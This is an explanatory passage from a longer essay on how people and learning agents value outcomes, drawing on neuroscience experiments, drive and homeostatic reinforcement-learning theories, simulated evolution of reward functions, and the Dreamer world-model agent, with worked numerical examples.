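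To find out how the brain arrived at the value, the researchers used the fact that neurons that respond to something usually respond less if it soon comes again. Each person learned abstract shapes that stood for two of the new foods and their four ingredients, and vividly imagined each food when its shape appeared. If imagining tea jelly reuses the neurons for tea, the response to tea jelly should be weaker just after tea than just after avocado. It was weaker in both the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that people need for remembering particular events. In the medial prefrontal cortex, the response to jelly was also weaker after tea, as if imagining the two together had linked them.

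Another nineteen people had tasted each of the new foods once before the experiment. Their brains showed less sign of assembling tea jelly from its parts, though the difference was clear only in the hippocampus and marginal in the medial prefrontal cortex. One taste seems to have made much of this assembly unnecessary. Repeated imagining had a similar effect. In the people who had never tasted the foods, the signs of assembly faded after the first third of the session, though the medial prefrontal cortex still tracked the value of their choices. The researchers suggest that by then these people had formed a memory of tea jelly from imagination alone and could use that instead.

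People could value tea jelly more simply, though, by averaging what tea and jelly are worth. They would then think of both ingredients without imagining a taste. One result counts against this explanation. The link between the ingredients was stronger in people who bid more for the new foods, even after the researchers allowed for how much each person liked the ingredients. But the correlation was only about 0.5, among nineteen people. Another reason for caution is that *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit* reports a similar weakening of the response, in an overlapping part of the medial prefrontal cortex, when people worked out how to build silhouettes from blocks and did not have to value anything. The tea jelly experiment is therefore good evidence that the brain assembles outcomes it has never experienced, but weaker evidence about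 how it decides whether they are good.

### Following a chain of associations

People can also value an unfamiliar outcome through its connections to familiar ones. Someone may expect a new restaurant to be good because it has the same chef as an old favourite. Wang, Schoenbaum and Kahnt (2020), in *Interactions between human orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus support model-based inference*, tested this kind of reasoning in a two-day task. Participants first saw pairs of abstract symbols in sequence, with no mention of money. They then learned that the second symbol brought a dollar in some pairs and nothing in the others. Finally, the researchers showed them all the symbols and asked whether to expect a dollar after each one. These included the first symbols of the pairs, which had never come with any outcome.

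Of the 29 participants, 24 learned the dollar symbols well enough for the analysis. They predicted a dollar more often for the opening symbols that led to it indirectly than for those that led to nothing. They took longer to answer for these opening symbols than for the symbols they had learned about directly, and those who remembered the pairs better also did better (a correlation of 0.68).

A cached value might explain this too. While people were learning that a symbol brought a dollar, its partner might have come to mind and picked up some of the value. Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the partner in brain activity during that stage and found none. Finding no traces in fMRI is weak evidence against this explanation, but they also cite a rat experiment that counts against it. When researchers switched off the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, during the test,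 the rats stopped responding to the indirect cues but kept responding to the direct ones. If the indirect cues had already had a cached value, the rats should have kept responding to them too.

In the human scans, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex also reflected the inferred outcome. Wang and colleagues trained a program to use patterns of this activity to distinguish symbols that brought a dollar from symbols that brought nothing. Without further training, the program could also sort the opening symbols by the outcome they led to, at better than chance. It could not do this with activity from the hippocampus, but the two regions became more closely coupled when people had to infer the outcome. The hippocampus may help to retrieve the links in the chain, while the orbitofrontal cortex represents the outcome at its end.

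However, the participants had to predict a dollar, which someone could do without caring about dollars. So the experiment mainly tests the world model and leaves open how people come to want an outcome they predict.

### Crisps now or seafood later

Lebreton, Bertoux and colleagues (2013), in *A Critical Role for the Hippocampus in the Valuation of Imagined Outcomes*, studied how people choose between a pleasure they can see and one they have to imagine. Participants could have one treat now or a more appealing one in a month, a year or ten years. The treats included food, from a packet of crisps to a plate of seafood on the Champs-Élysées, as well as plays, museum tours and football matches. Some came with a photograph and others with only a line of text. The most important trials offered a photographed treat now or a described treat later. In the control trials, both treats had a photograph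 or neither did.

In a pilot study, fifteen people also rated how much detail they had imagined for each described treat. The more detail they had imagined, the more they liked the treat and the more willing they were to wait for it. This could mean that detail makes a treat more attractive, or that people imagine things they already like in more detail. *Reward and Novelty Enhance Imagination of Future Events in a Motivational-Episodic Network* (Bulganin and Wittmann, 2015) gives some support to the second explanation. In that study, 21 people learned that certain words earned ten cents for a correct response, and the next day they imagined future events based on various words. Events based on the rewarded words were more vivid than events based on new words. The difference between rewarded words and familiar words that had earned nothing was small and narrowly missed statistical significance.

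Twenty more people made the same choices as in Lebreton's study while in a scanner, though the analysis excluded one who always chose the option on the right. The left hippocampus was more active when people chose a later treat that was described over an immediate one shown in a photograph, but it showed no such difference in the control trials. Parts of the prefrontal cortex were more active whenever people chose to wait, including in the control trials.

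To test whether people need the hippocampus for these choices, the researchers studied 20 patients with Alzheimer's disease, which damages the hippocampus. They compared them with 20 healthy older people and 14 patients with a form of frontotemporal dementia, which mainly damages the prefrontal cortex. The Alzheimer's patients were more impatient than the healthy group when the later treat had no photograph, but the difference was not reliable when both treats had one. The patients with frontotemporal dementia were impatient either way. These results fit the theory, but the overall test of whether the photographs' effect differed between groups was not significant.

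So Lebreton and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 new Alzheimer's patients and 15 new healthy people. They cut the longest delay to five years and kept only the food options, because many patients had found the sport and culture options awkward given their condition. The missing photograph had a significantly larger effect on the patients than on the healthy people.

If that result is right, the patients may like seafood as much as ever and still value a described seafood meal less because they have trouble imagining it. But Alzheimer's disease damages more than the hippocampus. Also, no trial offered a choice between a described treat now and a photographed treat later, so the patients may not have been impatient but only preferred whichever treat had a picture. Nobody received the treats. The healthy volunteers in the scanner believed they might, but they were all paid the same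 amount.

### Imagined meetings

Imagining an outcome may also change how much a person values the things in it. In *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019) asked participants to list 100 places and 150 people they knew, and to rate how much they liked each. For each participant, the researchers picked 28 places the participant felt neutral about, and paired half with people the participant liked and half with people they disliked. The participant then imagined meeting each person at the place paired with them, three times and in as much detail as possible.

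Afterwards, people liked the places more if they had imagined meeting someone they liked there. The scanning study had only 18 usable participants, because ten others moved their heads too much and two fell asleep. The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 people, after registering the plan in advance, and found the same difference. The repeat also removed a possible confound, because the liked people had been more familiar than the disliked ones in the original experiment but the two groups were equally familiar in the repeat.

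People also came to like places more after imagining meeting someone they disliked there, though the increase was smaller than when they imagined someone they liked. Thinking about a place several times may itself make people like it more, which could hide any decrease caused by the disliked person. Benoit and colleagues could not check this, because they had no places paired with neutral people. The experiment therefore shows that imagining a liked person at a place increases its value more than imagining a disliked person there, but not that imagination can lower a place's value.

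Six years later, Benoit and another group proposed a mechanism in *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues, 2025). In their experiment, 49 people chose repeatedly between acquaintances they felt neutral about. After each choice, they read a sentence describing a scene, such as Sally wishing them a happy birthday or returning a borrowed bicycle broken. They imagined the scene for eight seconds and rated how pleasant it was. For some acquaintances, 80 per cent of the scenes were pleasant, and for others 30 per cent. Over 96 trials, people came to choose the acquaintances who tended to appear in pleasant scenes.

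The researchers modelled this with the update rule for cached values, without the term for the next state, because each scene is complete in itself:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the stored value of an acquaintance, and r is 1 if the participant rated the imagined scene as pleasant and 0 if not. Each acquaintance starts with a Q of 0.5. If the learning rate α is 0.1, a pleasant scene with Sally raises her Q to 0.55, and the broken bicycle then lowers it to 0.495. Over many trials, Q drifts towards 0.8 for the luckier acquaintances and 0.3 for the others, assuming participants rate the scenes as the researchers intended.

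This rule fitted the choices of 32 of the 49 participants better than any of four alternatives, such as a tendency to repeat earlier choices. The prediction errors also matched activity in the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens and responds to prediction errors when people receive real rewards. In a separate rating after the scan, participants liked the luckier acquaintances more than before, although the real people had done nothing in the meantime.

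It is harder to be sure that the learning came from imagination. The experimenters supplied the sentences, so a participant could have learned that Sally's name tends to come with nice sentences without picturing anything. Dabas and colleagues reply that striatal activity tracked the whole eight seconds of imagining better than it tracked the appearance of the sentence. They also estimated from brain activity how vividly people were imagining, and for the luckier acquaintances, more vivid scenes brought stronger feelings. These findings make the simpler explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

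Taken at face value, the experiment suggests that cached and computed value are not fully separate. People computed how pleasant a scene would be, and the result changed a stored value that they later used to choose. Some artificial agents are designed to learn this way. The people received no juice or money, so their only reward was a feeling about something they imagined. The experiment can't show whether innate circuits produced that feeling or whether it came from things people had already learned to enjoy, like birthday wishes.

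### Patience

If imagining a future outcome makes it more attractive, that should also make people more willing to wait for it. Jan Peters and Christian Büchel tested this in 2010 by adding reminders of people's own plans to some offers of delayed money. People chose the delayed money more often when they saw a reminder, and activity in their medial prefrontal cortex and hippocampus was more closely linked.

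Hu, Kleinschmidt and colleagues (2017), in *A Reduction in Delay Discounting by Using Episodic Future Imagination*, repeated the experiment with 22 people and more demanding imagery. Each person prepared twelve future events, two for each of six delays between a week and a year, and described them in an interview. The events had to be realistic, matter to the person and have a definite time and place. In the scanner, people chose between €20 today and a larger sum later. They chose the later sum more often on the half of the 96 trials where a cue word prompted them to imagine one of their events in as much detail as they could.

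There is more than one way to explain the change. Many researchers describe patience with a formula in which the value of a delayed reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly:

V = R / (1 + kD)

Here R is what the reward would be worth now, D is the delay in days, and k measures impatience. (The discount factor γ from the dinner example instead reduces the value by the same proportion each day.) Suppose someone can have €20 now or €40 in thirty days, and that k is 0.05. The later sum is worth 40 / 2.5 = 16, so she takes the €20. If imagining next month lowers her k to 0.02, the later sum is worth 40 / 1.6 = 25, and she waits. She would also wait if k stayed the same but the thought of a holiday made €40 feel like €55, since 55 / 2.5 = 22. We can't tell from a single choice whether she has become more patient or has thought of a good use for the money.

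The results of Lebreton and colleagues support treating these explanations separately. In their experiments, people who imagined a treat in more detail liked it more, whatever the delay. They propose that the hippocampus makes a later option more attractive without changing the effect of the delay itself. In the money experiments, participants could see which trials asked them to imagine the future, so they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and chosen accordingly. Hu and colleagues asked for events that evoked no bad feelings, so their results don't show what happens when people imagine a future they dread.

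### The future self

When people imagine a future reward, they also have to imagine the person who will receive it. In the formula for value, the same agent waits for a reward and receives it, but people differ in how far they feel that the person who will collect their pension is really them. In 2009, Hal Hershfield and colleagues showed people pairs of circles that overlapped to varying degrees and asked which pair best showed how similar they felt to themselves in ten years. People who chose circles with more overlap were more patient about money and had more savings.

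Having savings might itself make the future feel closer, so in 2011 Hershfield and another group tried to change how people saw their future selves. Some participants met an aged version of themselves in virtual reality, and others saw themselves at their present age. Participants then divided an imaginary $1,000, and those who had seen the aged version put about twice as much into a retirement fund as the others. This is better evidence that how people see their future selves affects how much they save, though people may be more prudent with imaginary money than with their own.

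On the account this section has been testing, these people had changed their self-model. They already knew they would grow old, but they may have lacked a picture of an old person they recognised as themselves, whose comfort would therefore feel like their own future reward. Or they may have come to treat the older self much as they would treat a friend, and acted out of kindness rather than patience. The saving experiments don't show which explanation is right.

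### Waiting without imagining

In 2012 Donna Kwan and colleagues published evidence against the idea that people have to imagine the future to value it. They tested K.C., a man whom a motorcycle accident had left unable to remember events from his own life or imagine events in his future. When he chose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later, his choices were consistent and about as patient as other people's. Yet he could not imagine what he would do with the money or explain why he had chosen to wait. Other people with amnesia have also shown normal patience about money in tests.

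Imagining one's future is therefore not necessary for putting a value on delayed money. K.C. still had general knowledge, so he could know that €40 is more than €20 and that a month isn't very long, and he may have had a lifelong habit of waiting for the larger amount. Money suits that kind of reasoning because the offer includes a number, which a plate of seafood lacks. Lebreton and colleagues suggest this difference explains why a patient with a damaged hippocampus can choose normally about money while their own patients had trouble with described treats. A clean test would offer those treats to people like K.C., whose damage leaves the rest of their thinking more intact than Alzheimer's disease does.

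It is also unclear whether such patients benefit from the reminders that make other people more willing to wait. In 2015 Daniela Palombo and colleagues reported that they do not, as one would expect if the reminders work through imagination. In the same year Kwan's group reported that reminders did help some patients who had difficulty imagining the future. If so, a reminder may work partly by bringing a known fact to mind, such as a wedding in June, without the person imagining the event.

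### Mistaken forecasts

Even people with healthy brains are often wrong about how an imagined event will feel. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues compared such predictions with what people reported later. In one 1998 study, young academics expected to be unhappy for years if they were refused a permanent post. Academics who had been refused one a few years earlier were about as happy as those who had got one.

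Gilbert and Wilson argue that people picture an event and leave out most of what will surround it. The academic imagines the rejection letter but not the next job, the new colleagues or an ordinary good lunch. People also overlook how readily they will make sense of a disappointment and recover from it. If Gilbert and Wilson are right, the mistake comes more from the world model, especially the self-model, than from innate reward. Imagining the letter hurts about as much as it should, but the person wrongly treats that pain as typical of the next five years.

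Some psychologists think people's errors in predicting their feelings are smaller than they look. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that when researchers ask people how they will feel about an event, they predict their feelings about that event, but later report how they feel in general. If so, much of the apparent exaggeration comes from the wording of the questions. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias remains when researchers ask about the same feelings both times. The dispute is mainly about how large and how common the errors are.

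Mistakes of this kind matter more if imagined experiences also train stored values. A real disappointment corrects a value that was too high, but when people only imagine an outcome, they are checking their expectations against their own imagination. Benoit and colleagues warn that exaggerated imaginings could produce a distorted model of the world. Dabas and colleagues make a similar point about anxiety and depression. Someone who keeps imagining that parties will go badly may come to like parties less and stay at home, so they never have the good experience that would change their mind.

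## Where innate reward comes from: bodily set points and simulated evolution

A thirsty rat finds water rewarding, and a baby finds milk rewarding, without learning that they are good. The experiments so far have relied on innate rewards like these without explaining why animals have them. The explanation matters for human values because if innate reward covers only needs like hunger and thirst, curiosity and affection must somehow derive from those needs, but if it covers more, people may be born curious.

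### Drives and incentives

Clark Hull's theory of motivation dominated psychology in the 1940s and 1950s. He held that a bodily deficit, such as a lack of food, creates a drive that makes an animal act, and that whatever reduces the drive is rewarding. If a hungry rat presses a lever and gets food, its hunger falls and it becomes more likely to press again. A signal that regularly comes before the food, such as a light, becomes a secondary reward, and the rat will work for that too. On this theory, all motivation comes from a few needs, directly or through learning.

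Several findings weakened the theory. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that hungry rats would work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories. Four years later James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever repeatedly for a weak electric current in certain parts of the brain, which meets no bodily need. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, lists other examples. Hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to get somewhere new. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window, and Harry Harlow's monkeys worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without any external reward.

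Curiosity is more likely to be innate than learned. A follower of Hull could argue that animals learn it as a secondary reward because exploring has often led to food, but Singh and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Children start exploring very soon after birth, before they have had time to learn much about where it leads. Also, a secondary reward loses its appeal if the food stops coming, whereas animals will keep working for a chance to explore.

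Incentive theories explain behavior by the appeal of its outcome. Robert Bolles argued in the 1970s that animals act because they expect something good, rather than because a deficit pushes them. Toates's version kept a role for bodily needs. Feeding animals through a stomach tube helps distinguish these theories from Hull's. If reward is relief from hunger, a rat should value milk through the tube as much as milk it drinks. In 1952 Neal Miller and a colleague found that rats learned faster for milk they drank, though milk through the tube had some effect.

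Incentive concepts have since largely replaced drive concepts, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, though drive concepts still appear in neuroscience. But calling sweetness an incentive doesn't explain why it is one.

### Reward as a fall in drive

In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) return to Hull's idea and combine it with reinforcement learning. They object that theories of learning tend to be circular, since animals seek reward and reward is defined as whatever animals seek. They instead define reward in terms of the body's stability, which physiologists can measure independently.

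In their model, the body has several regulated variables, such as blood sugar and temperature, and each has a set point, its ideal level. Drive measures how far the body is from its set points:

D = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are numbers that determine the shape of the curve. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

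r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose that only food matters and that n is twice m, so the drive is the squared distance from the set point. If the set point is 10 and the animal's state is 4, the drive is 6² = 36. A meal that adds 3 brings the state to 7 and the drive to 9, for a reward of 27. A second meal brings the animal to its set point, for a reward of 9. A third takes it past the set point to 13, so the drive rises to 9 and the reward is −9.

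The same meal therefore has three different rewards under one fixed rule, because Keramati and Gutkin count hunger as part of the animal's state.

The curve also makes the agent cautious. From a state of 4, a guaranteed meal of 3 brings a reward of 27. An even chance of a meal of 6 or no meal provides the same amount of food on average, but the reward is either 36 or 0, which averages 18. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals avoid such gambles because a rare but severe shortage can kill.

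One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. With n = 4 and m = 2, the rewards for food alone are the same as before. But if the animal is also 6 units short of water, its drive is √(6⁴ + 6⁴), or about 50.9, and the first meal lowers it to √(3⁴ + 6⁴), or about 37.1. Thirst has reduced the reward of the meal from 27 to about 14. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need weakened another in this way, such as hunger reducing interest in sex.

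### Discounting

Seeking this kind of reward keeps an animal near its set point only if later rewards count for less. An animal that starts at 4 and eats two meals straight away gets rewards of 27 and 9. If it instead fasts until its state falls to 1 and its drive rises to 81, and then eats three meals, its rewards are −45, 45, 27 and 9. Both sets of rewards add up to 36, even though the animal could have starved while fasting. Without discounting, the total is always the first drive minus the last, because every drive in between is added once and subtracted once.

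With γ at 0.9, the first animal gets 27 + 0.9 × 9 = 35.1. The second gets only 23.9, because its loss comes early and the rewards that make up for it come later. For any path that ends at the set point, the general result is

Σₜ γᵗ rₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The animal can't change D₀. If γ is below 1, it therefore gets the most reward from the path with the smallest discounted sum of drives. If γ is 1, the second term disappears and all paths are equally good.

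Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason that animals discount the future at all. The algebra is sound, but the argument depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If an agent instead received a penalty at every moment equal to its current drive, it would have reason to keep its deviations small even without discounting.

### Acting before the need arises

Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals act before they have a deficit. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature dropped clearly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

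In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent also learns to warm up at the signal, because this prevents a larger temperature deviation later. They argue that the "wanting" equation, in which the body's current state scales how strongly a cue attracts the animal, can't explain this result, since the rats' temperature is still normal when the signal comes.

People can prepare for future needs by using a self-model, as the cook did when she predicted how hungry she would be at eight. The rats may not have had such a model. They had eight days to learn a cached value for warming up at the signal, which would produce the same behaviour.

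Keramati and Gutkin also describe an agent that uses a world model to work out how far each predicted food or drink would lower its drive. With a set point for sodium, the agent could value salt correctly the first time it ran short, as the rats in the salt experiment did. The current state of the agent's body determines how much reward an outcome brings, and the agent also has to predict that state.

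### Taste as an estimate

Food takes time to digest, but dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what food will do to the body. This estimate determines the reward, and the food's real effect determines how full the animal becomes.

This fits a 1969 experiment in which thirsty birds pecked a key for water. When a new key replaced the old one, birds that received the water in their mouths soon learned to peck the new key, but birds that received the same amount through a tube into the stomach didn't. Yet in a related test, the point at which birds stopped pecking depended only on the total amount of water, whichever way it reached the stomach.

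On this view, animals like saccharin because they overestimate what it will do for them. Sweet things usually contain calories, but saccharin doesn't. In 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues found that mice that could not taste sweetness still came to prefer sugar water to plain water, so signals the body produces after swallowing must matter too. Keramati and Gutkin allow for this by letting animals correct their estimates through experience. But then saccharin should lose some of its appeal once an animal has learned that it provides no energy.

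Their explanation of overeating departs further from Hull. For very tasty food, they add a bonus T to the reward, whatever the state of the body. When the drive is the squared distance, this is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the size of the meal. If T is 12 and each meal adds 3, the set point in effect moves from 10 to 12. The third meal in the earlier example now brings a reward of 3 instead of −9, so the agent eats it. The simulated agents do overeat, but the bonus rewards them without reducing any drive. Adding it means accepting, as incentive theories claim, that some food is rewarding because of its taste alone.

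### How much has to be innate

In this model, the genome must specify the set points and the drive curve, but it doesn't need to specify which actions are dangerous. To show this, Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point and didn't know what its actions would do. At each step, it could move one unit closer or one unit further away. In a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Each step away brought a penalty, so the agent learned to turn back long before it reached an extreme.

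Some dangers don't build up gradually, though. Once an animal is falling off a cliff, it is too late to learn to avoid the edge. Animals probably also need some innate fears, which would be hard to describe as deviations from a set point.

Some researchers doubt that the body has set points for things such as weight. They think weight may settle where opposing influences balance, as the water level in a lake does. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the same equations can describe such a balance. The mathematics may then still apply, but the set point explains less.

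Later work has extended the theory. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes how the brain could adjust learned values to the body's needs. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines the theory with neural networks to study eating over longer periods. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also form set points for learned goals.

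Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards tied to something the body regulates. It doesn't explain why people enjoy company or new things, or why parents sometimes sacrifice their own bodily needs for their children. The textbook chapter *Motivated behaviour* similarly notes that people often want to eat or have sex for reasons other than nutrition or having children.

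### Searching for a reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, begin with evolution instead of the body. They ask which reward function would give a learning agent the greatest fitness, which in nature would mean reproductive success. Their definition is

r* = the reward function r that maximizes E[F(h)]

where h is everything that happens to the agent during its life and F(h) is the fitness of that life. E is the average over the environments in which the agent might find itself. The reward function affects fitness because it determines what the agent learns to do, but the agent itself learns only from reward.

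The definition involves two kinds of adaptation. Over many lives, evolution can adapt the reward function to what most environments have in common. During its own life, each agent has to learn what is particular to its surroundings, such as where to find water.

In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues put agents on a six-by-six grid divided by walls, with food in one corner and water in another. The agents lived for 75,000 steps and learned cached values for their actions. An agent gained one point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After drinking, an agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

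The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Many did better than the obvious choice, which was to reward agents for being fed and ignore thirst, because fitness depended only on being fed. The best one penalized thirst, giving a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not.

All the reward functions that beat the best fitness-based one also penalized thirst. An agent that gets reward only for eating has to discover, through a long chain of steps, that drinking now will let it eat later. A penalty for thirst makes drinking worthwhile immediately. But when the penalty was too large, the agents spent so much time staying hydrated that they did not eat often enough.

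### Boxes

The next experiment tested whether something like play could arise in the same way. The grid had two boxes, and a closed box contained food when food was available. The food escaped if the agent did not eat it immediately after opening the box. An open box had a one in ten chance of closing at each step. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on whether each box was closed, half-open or open.

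In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. So the agents spent the first half of their lives opening boxes and learning the way between them, although this did not yet increase their fitness. When food appeared, they could start eating straight away, while agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

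The best reward function also led agents to run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. Other reward functions made agents open the boxes even more, but those agents often failed to stop and eat.

### A bird and a worm

The agents in these experiments learned cached values. In the 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues added an agent that plans with a world model. It is a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. The bird can see the worm only when they are on the same square. Once it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

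A good forager would remember which corridors it had already checked. The bird's world model includes only what it can perceive at the moment, so it keeps predicting worms in places where it has found them before. Its reward function can depend on whether it has just eaten and on how recently it took the same action in the same place:

r = β₁e + β₂(1 − 1/c)

Here e is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took that action there. The second part is 0 if the bird repeats an action at once and 0.9β₂ if it waits ten steps. The researchers searched for the best weights β₁ and β₂. The results are averages over 200 simulated lives of 10,000 steps each.

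| Reward function | Weight on eating (β₁) | Weight on novelty (β₂) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only, as in fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so random movement | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life because its mistaken predictions left it stuck. A bird that moved at random ate far more. The best reward function gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as eating. This kept the bird moving systematically from corridor to corridor, even though it didn't correct the bird's world model.

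### Why limited learners need curiosity

The best reward functions differed from fitness because the agents were limited. The box agents did not live long enough to work everything out from food alone, and the bird could not represent where it had already looked. With unlimited time, a stable environment and all the relevant information, an agent could learn the fittest behaviour from a reward for fitness itself. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels made a similar argument about human preferences in 2006. They argued that a person who fully understood the world would do best to care only about the number of their descendants, but that someone who understands it less well does better if they also care about food and sex.

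Curiosity can be innate because evolution could attach reward to novelty without specifying what will be new. No genome could list every window and puzzle that might interest a monkey, but in any environment an animal's brain can keep track of how long it has been since the animal last did something.

This kind of reward also has to last. In the version where food came late, agents would have stopped opening the boxes if the reward for doing so had worn off too soon.

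Psychologists often separate intrinsic motives, such as curiosity and play, from extrinsic ones, such as working for food. Singh and colleagues see this as a difference of degree that depends on how directly a behaviour leads to reproductive success. Sex leads to it more directly than childhood play does, but even sex only makes offspring more likely.

These simulations show that innate curiosity could be useful, but they don't show that human curiosity evolved this way. The researchers chose what the reward functions could depend on, and in the bird's case they included novelty because they expected exploration to help. They also searched for reward functions by computer, whereas evolution works through small inherited changes, each of which must survive. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) uses a more realistic process. Its agents inherit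 reward functions from their parents, and their births and deaths depend on their own age and energy, so no central program selects which agents survive or reproduce.

Juechems and Summerfield point out that in most artificial agents, curiosity supplements a reward that the designers have already chosen, so it only partly explains where reward comes from. Singh and colleagues don't fix any reward in advance, but they decide what counts as fitness. This is less of a problem for a theory about real animals, because nobody has to decide what counts as reproductive success in nature.

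### Regulation or evolution

The two explanations are largely compatible. The penalty for thirst in the first simulation looks much like one of Hull's drives, although the researchers did not include a set point or tell the agents to keep their bodies stable. Bodily regulation may be one of several things that evolution made rewarding because it helped ancestors reproduce. Keramati and Gutkin also think that evolution determines the set points and the shape of the drive curve. They propose that a large drive means the body is in a state that has become rare for the species over its evolution.

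The evolutionary account explains more, including why a hungry rat goes exploring and why a parent goes hungry for a child. But it is harder to test, because almost any motive might have helped some ancestor. Keramati and Gutkin's theory makes more specific predictions, such as that a very large portion of food can be worth less to an animal than a smaller one. It also predicts that if an animal has been working for one gram of food at a time and the portion suddenly drops to an eighth of a gram, the animal should respond in a rapid burst, then settle into a steady rate that is higher than before the drop.

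If innate reward only regulates the body, people must learn to value friendship and reputation by associating them with things like food and warmth, much as Hull believed. The evolutionary account allows that people may find company or approval innately rewarding. The simulations didn't test this because their agents lived alone. Approval would also be harder to reward than novelty. A brain can track how long ago it last tried a corridor, but it is less clear what an innate circuit could measure to tell whether a friend approves.

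## Dreamer: an artificial agent that learns values from imagined futures

If valuing something means expecting reward from imagined states, someone should be able to build an agent that works this way. Danijar Hafner and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, have come close with Dreamer, which they have developed through several versions. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third. Dreamer's designers wanted a general learning algorithm rather than a model of the brain, so its success is not evidence about people. But it shows that the parts of the account can work together, and they can say exactly what each part does.

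### Predicting the next state

One of Dreamer's tasks is Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up blocks and make them into tools. At each step, the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel image, a list of what it is carrying, and its levels of health, hunger and breath. An encoder compresses these inputs into a short code, and a second network keeps a running memory of earlier codes and actions. The code and the memory together make up the agent's state.

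Before the next picture arrives, the world model uses the memory to predict that picture's code. It learns by comparing its prediction with the actual code. Another network has to rebuild the picture from the state, which prevents the encoder from discarding everything that is hard to predict. Given five frames from an unfamiliar maze and a list of actions, the trained model can predict the next 45 frames.

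The world model also predicts how much reward each state brings and whether the game will continue. The real reward comes from a rule the designers wrote, and Dreamer learns to predict it from recorded examples.

Most of what Dreamer learns about the world doesn't depend on reward. On a set of 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues trained the agent's states once without the signals from reward and value, and once without the signal from reconstructing the image. Performance depended mainly on the reconstruction signal.

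### Learning from imagined futures

Dreamer imagines by running its world model forward without acting in its environment. It starts from a state in its stored experience. A network called the actor chooses an action, and the world model predicts the next state and its reward. This repeats for 15 steps, using the compressed states instead of pictures. The critic then estimates how much reward would follow.

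Dreamer combines the predicted rewards with the critic's estimates, working backwards from the last imagined state:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the predicted reward, vₜ₊₁ is the critic's estimate for the next state, and γ is the discount factor. The term cₜ is 1 if the game continues and 0 if it ends. At the last imagined state, R is simply the critic's estimate. The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, determines how far the calculation trusts the imagined future over the critic, and Dreamer sets it to 0.95. (The paper prints vₜ in place of vₜ₊₁, but the standard formula uses the value of the next state.)

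The dinner with the sick friend shows what λ does. Shopping brings −1, cooking 0 and dinner now only 4, after which the evening ends. Suppose that the world model already predicts the poor dinner, but the critic still has its old values of 7.1 for setting out, 9 for starting to cook and 10 for sitting down. With γ at 0.9, the three steps are:

- Dinner: R₃ = 4
- Cooking: R₂ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 4) = 3.87
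- Shopping: R₁ = −1 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 3.87) = 2.71

The answer would be the old cached value of 7.1 if λ were 0, and the fully computed value of 2.24 if λ were 1.

Dreamer trains the critic towards these results, so the critic's estimate for setting out falls from 7.1. The actor learns from the difference, and since 2.71 is well below 7.1, it becomes less likely to go shopping. The actor also gets a small bonus for varying its actions, which keeps it exploring.

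The cook who relied on cached values needed several poor dinners to change her mind. Dreamer can learn from imagined outcomes instead, as people seemed to do in the experiment by Dabas and colleagues. The rewards it predicts for those outcomes can be wrong, so Hafner and colleagues also train the critic on recorded rewards, but give this training less than a third of the weight of training on imagined outcomes.

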